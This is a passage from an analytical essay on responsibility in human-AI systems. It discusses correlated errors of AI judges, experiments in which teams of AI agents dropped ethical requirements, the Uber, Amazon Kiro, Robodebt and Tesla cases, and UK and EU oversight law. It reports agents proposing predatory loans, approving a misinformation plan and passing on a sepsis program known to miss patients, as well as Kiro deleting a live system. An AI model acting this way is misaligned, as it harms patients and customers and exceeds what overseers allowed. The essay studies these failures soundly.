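where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. If r is 0, nine judges count as nine votes, and if r is 1, they count as one. Here the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right in 91% of cases, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

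Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are closer to differences of opinion. The models tested are no longer the best available, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer.

Choosing a different kind of checker may still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other developer's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the advantage may have come from using a better reviewer.

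### The same agent, alone and in a team

Besides adding checkers, developers can divide a task among a team of AI agents, each doing a different part. These teams offer an unusual test of the system approach, because a researcher can put identical copies of one model into two arrangements. The agents don't get tired or hope that a colleague will do their work, at least not in the ordinary sense. If a team of copies does worse than one copy working alone, differences in character between team members can't be the reason.

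*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten tasks involved writing proposals for a consultancy's clients, and two involved writing software. With Anthropic's Opus 4.1, teams on average did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones.

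In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, on the ground that this would be predatory lending. Shen and colleagues report that a team of agents instead proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split each software task into parts, and any ethical requirement it didn't include in a part tended to disappear. In the consultancy, agents that raised ethical concerns got no reply, and the others dropped them from later emails. Review often failed too. In one run, an agent that had built a fairly balanced news recommender approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without pointing out that it conflicted with the agent's own work.

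The results varied by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethical gap nearly closed on the consultancy tasks and a hospital task but stayed the same size on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, though one of them scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

### A named safety lead

In November, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. Its main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient.

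The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, but the $100,000 budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between missing cases and overspending. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

A single agent wrote the whole program in one condition. In the other, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. The table shows how many points higher each arrangement scored than the plain team:

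| Model | Sepsis: single agent | Sepsis: team with a safety lead | Sepsis: team with a lead and a written specification | News: single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 79 | 84 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 23 | 29 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 38 | 36 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | −1 | 11 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 16 | 19 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. On sepsis, its best arrangement scored 84 points higher than its plain teams. Since no score can exceed 100, the plain teams caught at most 16% of cases on average, or about four patients in 28. A program with perfect judgement could have caught 14 within the budget. Some of these programs probably worked badly, so the gap is probably not entirely due to a decision to put money before lives.

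The small gap for Sonnet 4.6 offers limited reassurance, because the single agent was also missing cases that the same model could catch. Adding a safety lead raised the Sonnet 4.6 teams' score by 16 points, to well above the single agent's.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried assigning each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably work either. Similarly, Liu and Wu found that telling doctors they were fully responsible hardly changed their accuracy.

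In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and made one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the range of single agents on all five models. It also worked best on the news task, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

### Were the agents only following instructions?

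Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group becomes less ready to act when others could too. To measure this, they had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Plain teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than plain teams, and adjusting for these behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

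The experiment shows that the arrangement caused the gap, because the researchers controlled who worked alone and who worked in a team. It is weaker evidence about the reason, because they did not randomly assign the testing and fixing, and something else about the teams could have affected both those behaviours and the score. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10.

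One could also object that the agents were only following their instructions. A coder assigned one module is supposed to write that module, and an agent that rewrites other people's files without being asked can be dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that staying within an assigned task can be sensible. On this reading, nobody had given the agents the job, so they did not leave it to someone else.

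The objection barely weakens the system approach, since both trace the failure to how the manager divided the work. It does weaken the comparison with bystanders in an emergency. Even among people, *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) notes, diffusion of responsibility can't fully explain why bystanders don't act, because they sometimes report that they hadn't expected anyone else to help.

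But obedience doesn't explain everything either. The gap did not reliably close even when the researchers told every coder to fix any safety problem, whichever module it came from, which made checking the whole system part of every coder's instructions. Giving that job to one lead coder worked better. This looks more like diffusion of responsibility, though the lead may also have done better because testing the whole system was its main task, while the others still had modules to finish.

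The safety lead has much the same job as the official Thompson would appoint to watch for structural defects. The agents' failures suggest that the insurer's official should also run old claims through the whole process, from scanning to approval, instead of relying on reports about each part.

The agents failed in two ways that investigators of human errors could easily confuse. In some runs, no agent tested the finished program, so none knew that it missed patients. In others, an agent saw the missed cases and passed the program on anyway. A person who did not know about the missed cases may have a good excuse if nobody asked them to test the whole system. A narrow job description is a much poorer excuse for someone who says nothing despite knowing that patients will come to harm.

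## What investigations of real failures found

Someone investigating a real failure has a single sequence of events and must work out what another person would have done, whereas researchers can give one task to 20 people, or to 30 copies of an agent, and count the failures. How well investigators can do this depends on the evidence available. US safety investigators had video and a second-by-second computer log of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. An Australian royal commission could compel officials and ministers to testify about a benefits scheme. For an outage at Amazon, outsiders have only the company's statements and what employees told reporters.

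### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

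| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
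| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Herzberg was blamed first. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that the collision would have been difficult to avoid and that the driver, Vasquez, could apparently have done little (Jenkins, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*, 2018). The chief was relying on video in which Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who went to the site at night found that people could see considerably further than the video suggests. The police later called the crash "entirely avoidable" and said that Vasquez had been streaming a television show (Insurance Journal, 2019).

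The NTSB found several faults in the software. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to watch for such people, so it knew that people crossed this way.

When the software did recognise an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow gradually, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe.

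The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with the braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but an independent British test with a dummy also found that the system would stop the car in time or slow it significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's system on.

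In the autumn of 2017, Uber also removed the second operator, who had sat beside the driver and recorded what the software did, and gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and supervisors rarely looked at video from the cameras facing the operators. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives urging them to bring back the second operator.

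### What the board meant by "probable cause"

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Uber test vehicle's collision with Herzberg, a pedestrian, was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also attributed three contributing factors to Uber's "inadequate safety culture", namely inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. The other factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions at Uber.

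The NTSB does not assign blame, but its wording makes this easy to forget. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) says the board considered Vasquez's inattention the "main cause", a stronger claim than the board made. Officials had similarly overstated what the 94% figure for road crashes showed.

The board named Vasquez as the probable cause and treated the company that gave her the task of watching for automation failures as only a contributor. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors consultant Marc Green argues that this conclusion doesn't follow from the board's own analysis. The board called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that people are very poor at watching for automation failures. Green suspects that "probable cause" means the event closest to the accident.

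He is probably right about how the board uses the term, but he is less convincing when he says it doesn't matter whether Vasquez was watching a show or doing something for work. More than 70 uneventful trips around the same loop help explain why her mind would wander and why looking away felt safe. They do less to explain why she would stream a show throughout a trip when she knew that Uber banned phones.

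### Would another operator have seen Herzberg?

The result of the substitution test depends on how one describes the error. If Vasquez's error was to stop watching an uneventful road, many competent operators would probably have done the same. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, although it seldom checked. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. One of those dismissed had designed the poster in Uber's garage warning operators not to use their phones. He and another dismissed operator told Wired that they would not have picked up their phones with a second person in the car. They have an obvious reason to blame the policy of one operator per car, but the effect they describe is plausible.

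The evidence is much thinner if her error was to look down for 34% of the time that the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. The 18 cases show that she was not the only operator who used a phone, but not how many used one this much. Uber had cameras in its cars, so a random sample of the footage could have shown how many did.

The rules Vasquez worked under also differed in how easy they were to follow. Nobody can watch a quiet road for hours without lapses, just as no claims officer can open every attachment at 400 drafts a day. But she could easily have kept her phone in her bag. Her failure to watch the road continuously is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, while her phone use is much stronger evidence.

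Her lawyers disputed which phone she was looking at. They said the show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she read an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. If they were right, she was doing something for her employer, and more of her colleagues might have done the same. The NTSB had records of continuous streaming and video of her putting a phone in the console before the trip. She had told investigators she was using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed she wasn't. The case ended in a plea, so no jury decided between these accounts.

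An attentive operator might also have hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would "likely" have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A police officer driving the same car at night saw a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and taking part in a visibility test. Green concludes that some normal drivers would also have hit her.

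About 19 minutes before the crash, the software signalled that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, the software alerted her a fifth of a second before impact. Volvo's system would have warned her 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before, whether or not she looked up.

### One defendant

Sheila Polk (2019), the prosecutor who first reviewed the case, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". The substitution test addresses what an operator would have seen, but not what she should have seen, which depends on the care she owed to other people.

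Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR quotes the prosecutor as saying she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that once Uber left her alone in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

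The term "moral crumple zone" doesn't fully describe Vasquez's role, because she had real control over her phone use. She had no control over the automatic braking, how the software treated pedestrians, or the lack of a second operator. Prosecutors charged only her, although Uber's choices put people at risk on every trip, whoever was driving.

### Two accounts of an outage at Amazon

There has been no comparable public investigation of the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in which its coding agent Kiro deleted a live system. The *Financial Times* based its account on employees. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays that account, and Amazon published a rebuttal. They differ as follows:

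| | Amazon | The *Financial Times*, citing employees |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A brief interruption to one cost-tracking service in one region, with no customer inquiries | A 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro make changes |
| Why | A misconfigured role gave an engineer "broader permissions than expected" | Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, and nobody else had to approve the change |
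| The part played by AI | A coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem | A "foreseeable" result of letting an agent fix a problem without intervention |
| Other incidents | No second event affected AWS | A second outage involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer |

From the start of the public dispute, Amazon told reporters that the outage was "user error, not AI error", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Afterwards, the company introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which requires a colleague to check before an engineer can change live systems.

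Amazon's explanation is odd because much of it describes a fault in the arrangement. If the same thing could have happened with any tool, it could probably have happened to other engineers with the same role. And if a second person's approval would have caught the error, the lack of that approval is at least part of the cause. The new rule doesn't prove this, since a company can sensibly add a safeguard after a careless error. But it fits the employees' account of a missing approval better than the idea of one bad engineer.

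The substitution test has no clear result here. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon says that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. So either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro not to ask, and Amazon's public statements don't make clear which. A colleague might well have refused a plain request to delete a live system, but most colleagues might have approved the request if it was vague or one of hundreds, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of developers to use Kiro every week and tracked how many did. This may have encouraged people to give Kiro tasks they would otherwise have done themselves, but nobody has shown that it affected this engineer.

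### The dispute in March

Amazon and the Financial Times argued again in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates Amazon's first rebuttal to 20 February and its second to 11 March. In the second, Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages and pointed out that the newspaper had corrected parts of its story. Amazon said that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer in that case had followed wrong advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

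*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting at which staff discussed the outages. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing finding, or someone may have been correcting a mistake in a draft, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the incident reports.

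Even on Amazon's account, the two explanations overlap in the wiki incident. The engineer made a commission error, and the outdated wiki was a latent condition. Amazon also conceded that its systems had let a "user error" have a broader impact than it should have. An investigator would want to know whether the tool showed the engineer where its advice came from and how old the page was, because that would have given the engineer an easy way to check.

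### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule simple enough to apply with a calculator, not AI in the current sense. The case is still useful because the Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in 2023, traced the failure from caseworkers up to the cabinet.

From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported while receiving benefits with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave only totals for longer periods. The scheme therefore divided annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

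Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. She owes nothing. (The amounts are invented and the benefit rules simplified.)

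Before the scheme, a compliance officer would look into such a mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain it, often years later and without the payslips. If the recipient didn't explain it, the software could apply the average and raise a debt without an officer deciding anything. The government went from opening about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

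The government first blamed the recipients. In late 2016 the minister responsible said on television that the government would track down people who owed money and that some might go to prison. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from roughly 433,000 people. The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

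The caseworkers pass the substitution test easily, because many debts involved no decision that a more careful person could have made differently. Some of them noticed the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the commission that she had warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe, but averaging continued until late 2019. The test can miss cases like hers, in which someone did act differently and still couldn't stop the debts.

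Senior officials had more power and better information. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention that the law would need to change. The commission concluded that the head of the human services department knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister at the time, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denied.

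The senior officials might pass too if we ask only whether their peers did the same, since many people in several offices kept the scheme going for more than four years. But an official who had read the legal advice was in much the same position as the lawyers in *Lacey* after the special master's warning. Officials who had heard only that averaging was an established practice have a better excuse. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached its code of conduct 97 times between them.

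### Why cases like these can mislead

People investigated these failures because the harm was large or somebody spoke to a reporter. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. If operators used their phones on 10,000 of those trips, there would be a one in five chance that the operator was using a phone on the fatal trip, even if phone use had no effect on safety. The NTSB's timeline is good evidence that distraction mattered on this trip, because it shows what Vasquez could have seen and when, but it can't show how much phone use raised the risk across the fleet.

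Successes are even harder to find in the records. Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Such a list leaves out the collisions that operators prevented, although operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing where they shouldn't. News reports also leave out engineers who reject an AI agent's plan to delete a live system. If operators prevented 500 collisions for each one they missed, relying on them was a better decision than the Tempe crash suggests, though Uber could still have added other protections.

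Investigators also tend to find the kind of cause they look for. Prosecutors look for someone who committed a crime, and in Tempe they charged Vasquez. The royal commission's terms of reference required it to examine who designed Robodebt and who was responsible for it, so it spent much of its time on officials and ministers. Kroll and colleagues write that safety analysts should generally assume that the people running a system are acting in good faith. That is usually a sensible starting assumption, but an analyst who never questions it would have trouble explaining why an official ignored legal advice.

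Green asks who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the harm. This moves attention from Vasquez to Uber, which had months to design its tests. But it also leads him to conclude that Herzberg's behaviour was probably the major cause of her own death, because she could have waited for the car to pass. The rule used to choose the cause can therefore favour the operator, the company or the person who died, even when the facts are the same.

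## How the law divides fault between operator, employer and maker

Legal rules determine in advance who pays for a harm and whom a court can punish. The prosecutors in Tempe could only decide whether to charge someone, but a civil jury can divide the fault for a crash between the driver and the carmaker, as a jury in Miami did in August 2025.

### One crash, two parties at fault

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering, and McGee was pressing the accelerator to go faster than the system's 45 mph limit for that road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

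The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) shows strong evidence against McGee. He accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph. In the three months he had owned the car, it had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

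But the strikeouts also counted against Tesla. After one, McGee would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict him. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. The car also detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alert and did not brake.

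Tesla argued before the trial that McGee was the only real cause. Judge Beth Bloom disagreed, because under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes, and each need only be a substantial factor. She also distinguished what McGee knew about his duty from what he expected of the car. He had testified that watching the road was his job, but that he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. A driver can know that he is responsible and still pay less attention because he believes the car will correct his mistakes.

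Bloom treated the warnings in a similar way. Everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous, but a jury could find the danger of relying on Autopilot less obvious, given its name and Tesla's claims about it. She considered the messages on the car's screen instructions rather than warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning injury or death.

At that stage, she was deciding only whether a reasonable jury could side with the victims, so her order doesn't establish that Autopilot made McGee inattentive. The victims' own experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in any car, and drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign.

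### What 33% of the fault costs

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and the total compensation for the parents and Angulo was about $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share of this, which Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts at $42.6 million, with $19.5 million going to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that McGee had settled separately with the victims.

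Marquette University Law School points out that if McGee had been the one injured, his 67% share of the fault would have barred him from collecting anything from Tesla in most states. Shared-fault rules therefore expose a company to less liability when its product mostly endangers its own users than when it endangers bystanders.

Shared fault also weakens a company's incentive to prevent crashes, because it pays for only part of the harm. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, a third of the total, but punitive damages raised what it owed to nearly twice the whole loss. That may be too much for one crash, or it may roughly make up for the crashes after which nobody sues successfully.

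The punitive award is now one of the main points in dispute. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July, Florida's attorney general and two others asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and notes that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

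The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups make the fullest argument against any liability in their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The victims had argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that none of these features was standard in 2019, and that a car designed to brake for obstacles outside its lane may also brake for nothing and cause a collision behind it. It also argues that a company may decide not to add any safety features if it can add one and still be held liable for leaving out others.

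This is a good objection to the demand for more braking, but it doesn't address the strikeouts. Tesla could have blocked Autopilot for a week after a driver's fifth strikeout without adding a sensor, and it had the strikeout records before the crash, so the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. The records would also help with the substitution test. If most owners collected strikeouts as fast as McGee, Autopilot was making ordinary drivers inattentive. If hardly any did, McGee was unusually careless, but Tesla could have identified him from the records.

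The verdict seems to have made Tesla more willing to settle. The company had turned down a $60 million settlement in this case, but Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that it settled at least four other Autopilot suits afterwards. It is harder to tell whether such verdicts lead companies to improve driver monitoring, since regulators and competitors also push them to do so.

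### When the operator has an employer

McGee was driving his own car, but the claims officer works for the insurer. Employers generally have to pay for harm that employees negligently cause at work, so the woman could pursue the insurer if the officer was careless. If the officer took reasonable care, the woman would need to show that the insurer itself was negligent, for example in setting the target.

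Colorado Lawyer describes Colossus, a program that many American insurers adopted in the late 1990s and early 2000s to value injury claims. The insurers called it advisory and said their adjusters could depart from its figures. Lawsuits and investigations revealed that the figures often put heavy pressure on settlements anyway, and Allstate settled with regulators in several states over its use of the program.

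The article distinguishes assistance from substitution. A system assists if someone who understands its limits evaluates its output and can override it. It substitutes for that person if workload or performance targets make its output effectively decide the case, regardless of written policy. At 400 drafts a day, the system looks much more like a substitute for the officer. The insurer could not easily escape liability by blaming the officer, because an employee's foreseeable reliance on the system does not generally break the chain of causation between the employer's negligence and the harm.

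The author represents injured people, so he has some reason to favour this reading, and a court would still want evidence of how the office worked. But a court can evidently treat a failure as structural under ordinary negligence law. That gives the insurer a reason to test its target before using it, although the insurer can still discipline the officer after paying the woman.

### Britain's immunity for the user

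Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles before a journey whether the person in the car has to watch the road. A "user-in-charge" is someone in a vehicle with an authorised self-driving feature switched on who is in a position to take control but is not controlling it. That person does not commit an offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for the driving instead. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation.

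The immunity has exceptions. If the car demands that the user take over, the user becomes answerable for the driving once the time allowed runs out. The user must also be fit to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The takeover exception could make the user a moral crumple zone again if cars handed over control just before a crash. To prevent this, the Act requires that the user can notice the demand and has enough time to prepare, and that the car can cope safely if the user doesn't respond. In Tempe, the alert came far too late to give the operator time to prepare.

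Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes that a 2018 law had already given insurers the job of compensating people hurt in accidents involving automated vehicles. The insurer pays before fault is settled and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks without assigning blame, so compensation, punishment and prevention remain largely separate.

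This rule is the most structural because it stops punishing people for failing at a task they do badly. But it would not have helped McGee, who would have counted as an ordinary driver because Autopilot requires constant supervision. People who use driver assistance remain fully responsible for watching the road, even though the system gives them little to do.

Britain is dealing with part of that problem by controlling what companies call their products. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* describes marketing restrictions, due to take effect on 7 January 2027, that seem intended to stop companies from presenting driver assistance as self-driving. Tesla's own surveys, which Bloom cited, found that a significant number of consumers thought "Autopilot" meant a car that could drive itself.

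Most of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has yet to be implemented. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closes consultation* records that a consultation on the principles for judging whether a vehicle is safe enough closed on 9 September. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, so nobody yet knows how often courts will have to decide whether a user had a fair chance to take over.

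### The EU's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates how people and certain AI systems work together, whether or not anyone has come to harm. Article 14 requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

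Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act gives victims no compensation.

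These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The list includes the use of AI by public agencies to grant or refuse benefits, and by insurers to price life or health cover. It may not include a private insurer's use of AI to decide claims, so the claims office could fall outside the rules altogether.

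A public benefits agency that copied the insurer's process could give its officers a course on automation bias, a reject button and a written right to stop the system, and still allow them 72 seconds a file. Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A regulator could argue that an officer with 72 seconds lacks "the necessary support" and that the oversight is not effective, but the agency would have grounds to disagree.

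The clause on automation bias also leans toward the person approach. It requires developers to help people stay aware of the bias, but training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from flawed advice. The duty to design systems that people can oversee is more promising. An agency could test whether its officers can oversee a system by planting wrong drafts in the queue and counting how many they catch.

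Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify most matches before anyone acts on them. The second check adds less if both people compare the same blurred image with the same suggested face.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. (He is not the Marc Green who wrote about the Tempe crash.) In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He also argued that because the policies seem to provide a safeguard, they help agencies justify flawed algorithms that they might otherwise have had to reject. Responsibility then shifts to front-line staff.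 Green would require agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works in practice, then submit both justifications for public review.

Htin argues that a regulator who requires human overseers to do a task that people can't perform reliably is in effect "mandating a breach of duty", because the overseers will eventually fail and take the blame. Htin would keep human oversight but hold a deployer negligent if it puts someone in the role without designing the work around what people can do.

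In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reply more fully to Green. They agree that bad oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They think the remedy is to design oversight better and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also divide oversight into at least three layers. At the benefits agency, an officer would correct individual drafts, a second person would track errors across thousands of files and have the system changed, and a third would enforce the legal rules.

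The reply is convincing where oversight can work but an organisation has arranged it badly. An approval that prevents no harm would not count as effective, however many officers signed it. But Gaube and colleagues leave open what to do when effective oversight is impossible, which is where Green's objection is strongest. They also drew their framework from existing research and did not test whether its three layers reduce harm.

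The value of an oversight rule depends on what would happen without it. If the agency would have bought the system anyway, the rule helps a little, because even an officer who can check only one draft in five catches some errors. But the rule has made claimants worse off if the promise of human review persuaded officials to replace a more accurate process. Green's proposal has the advantage of making the agency produce this comparison before it buys the system.

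### Making the maker pay

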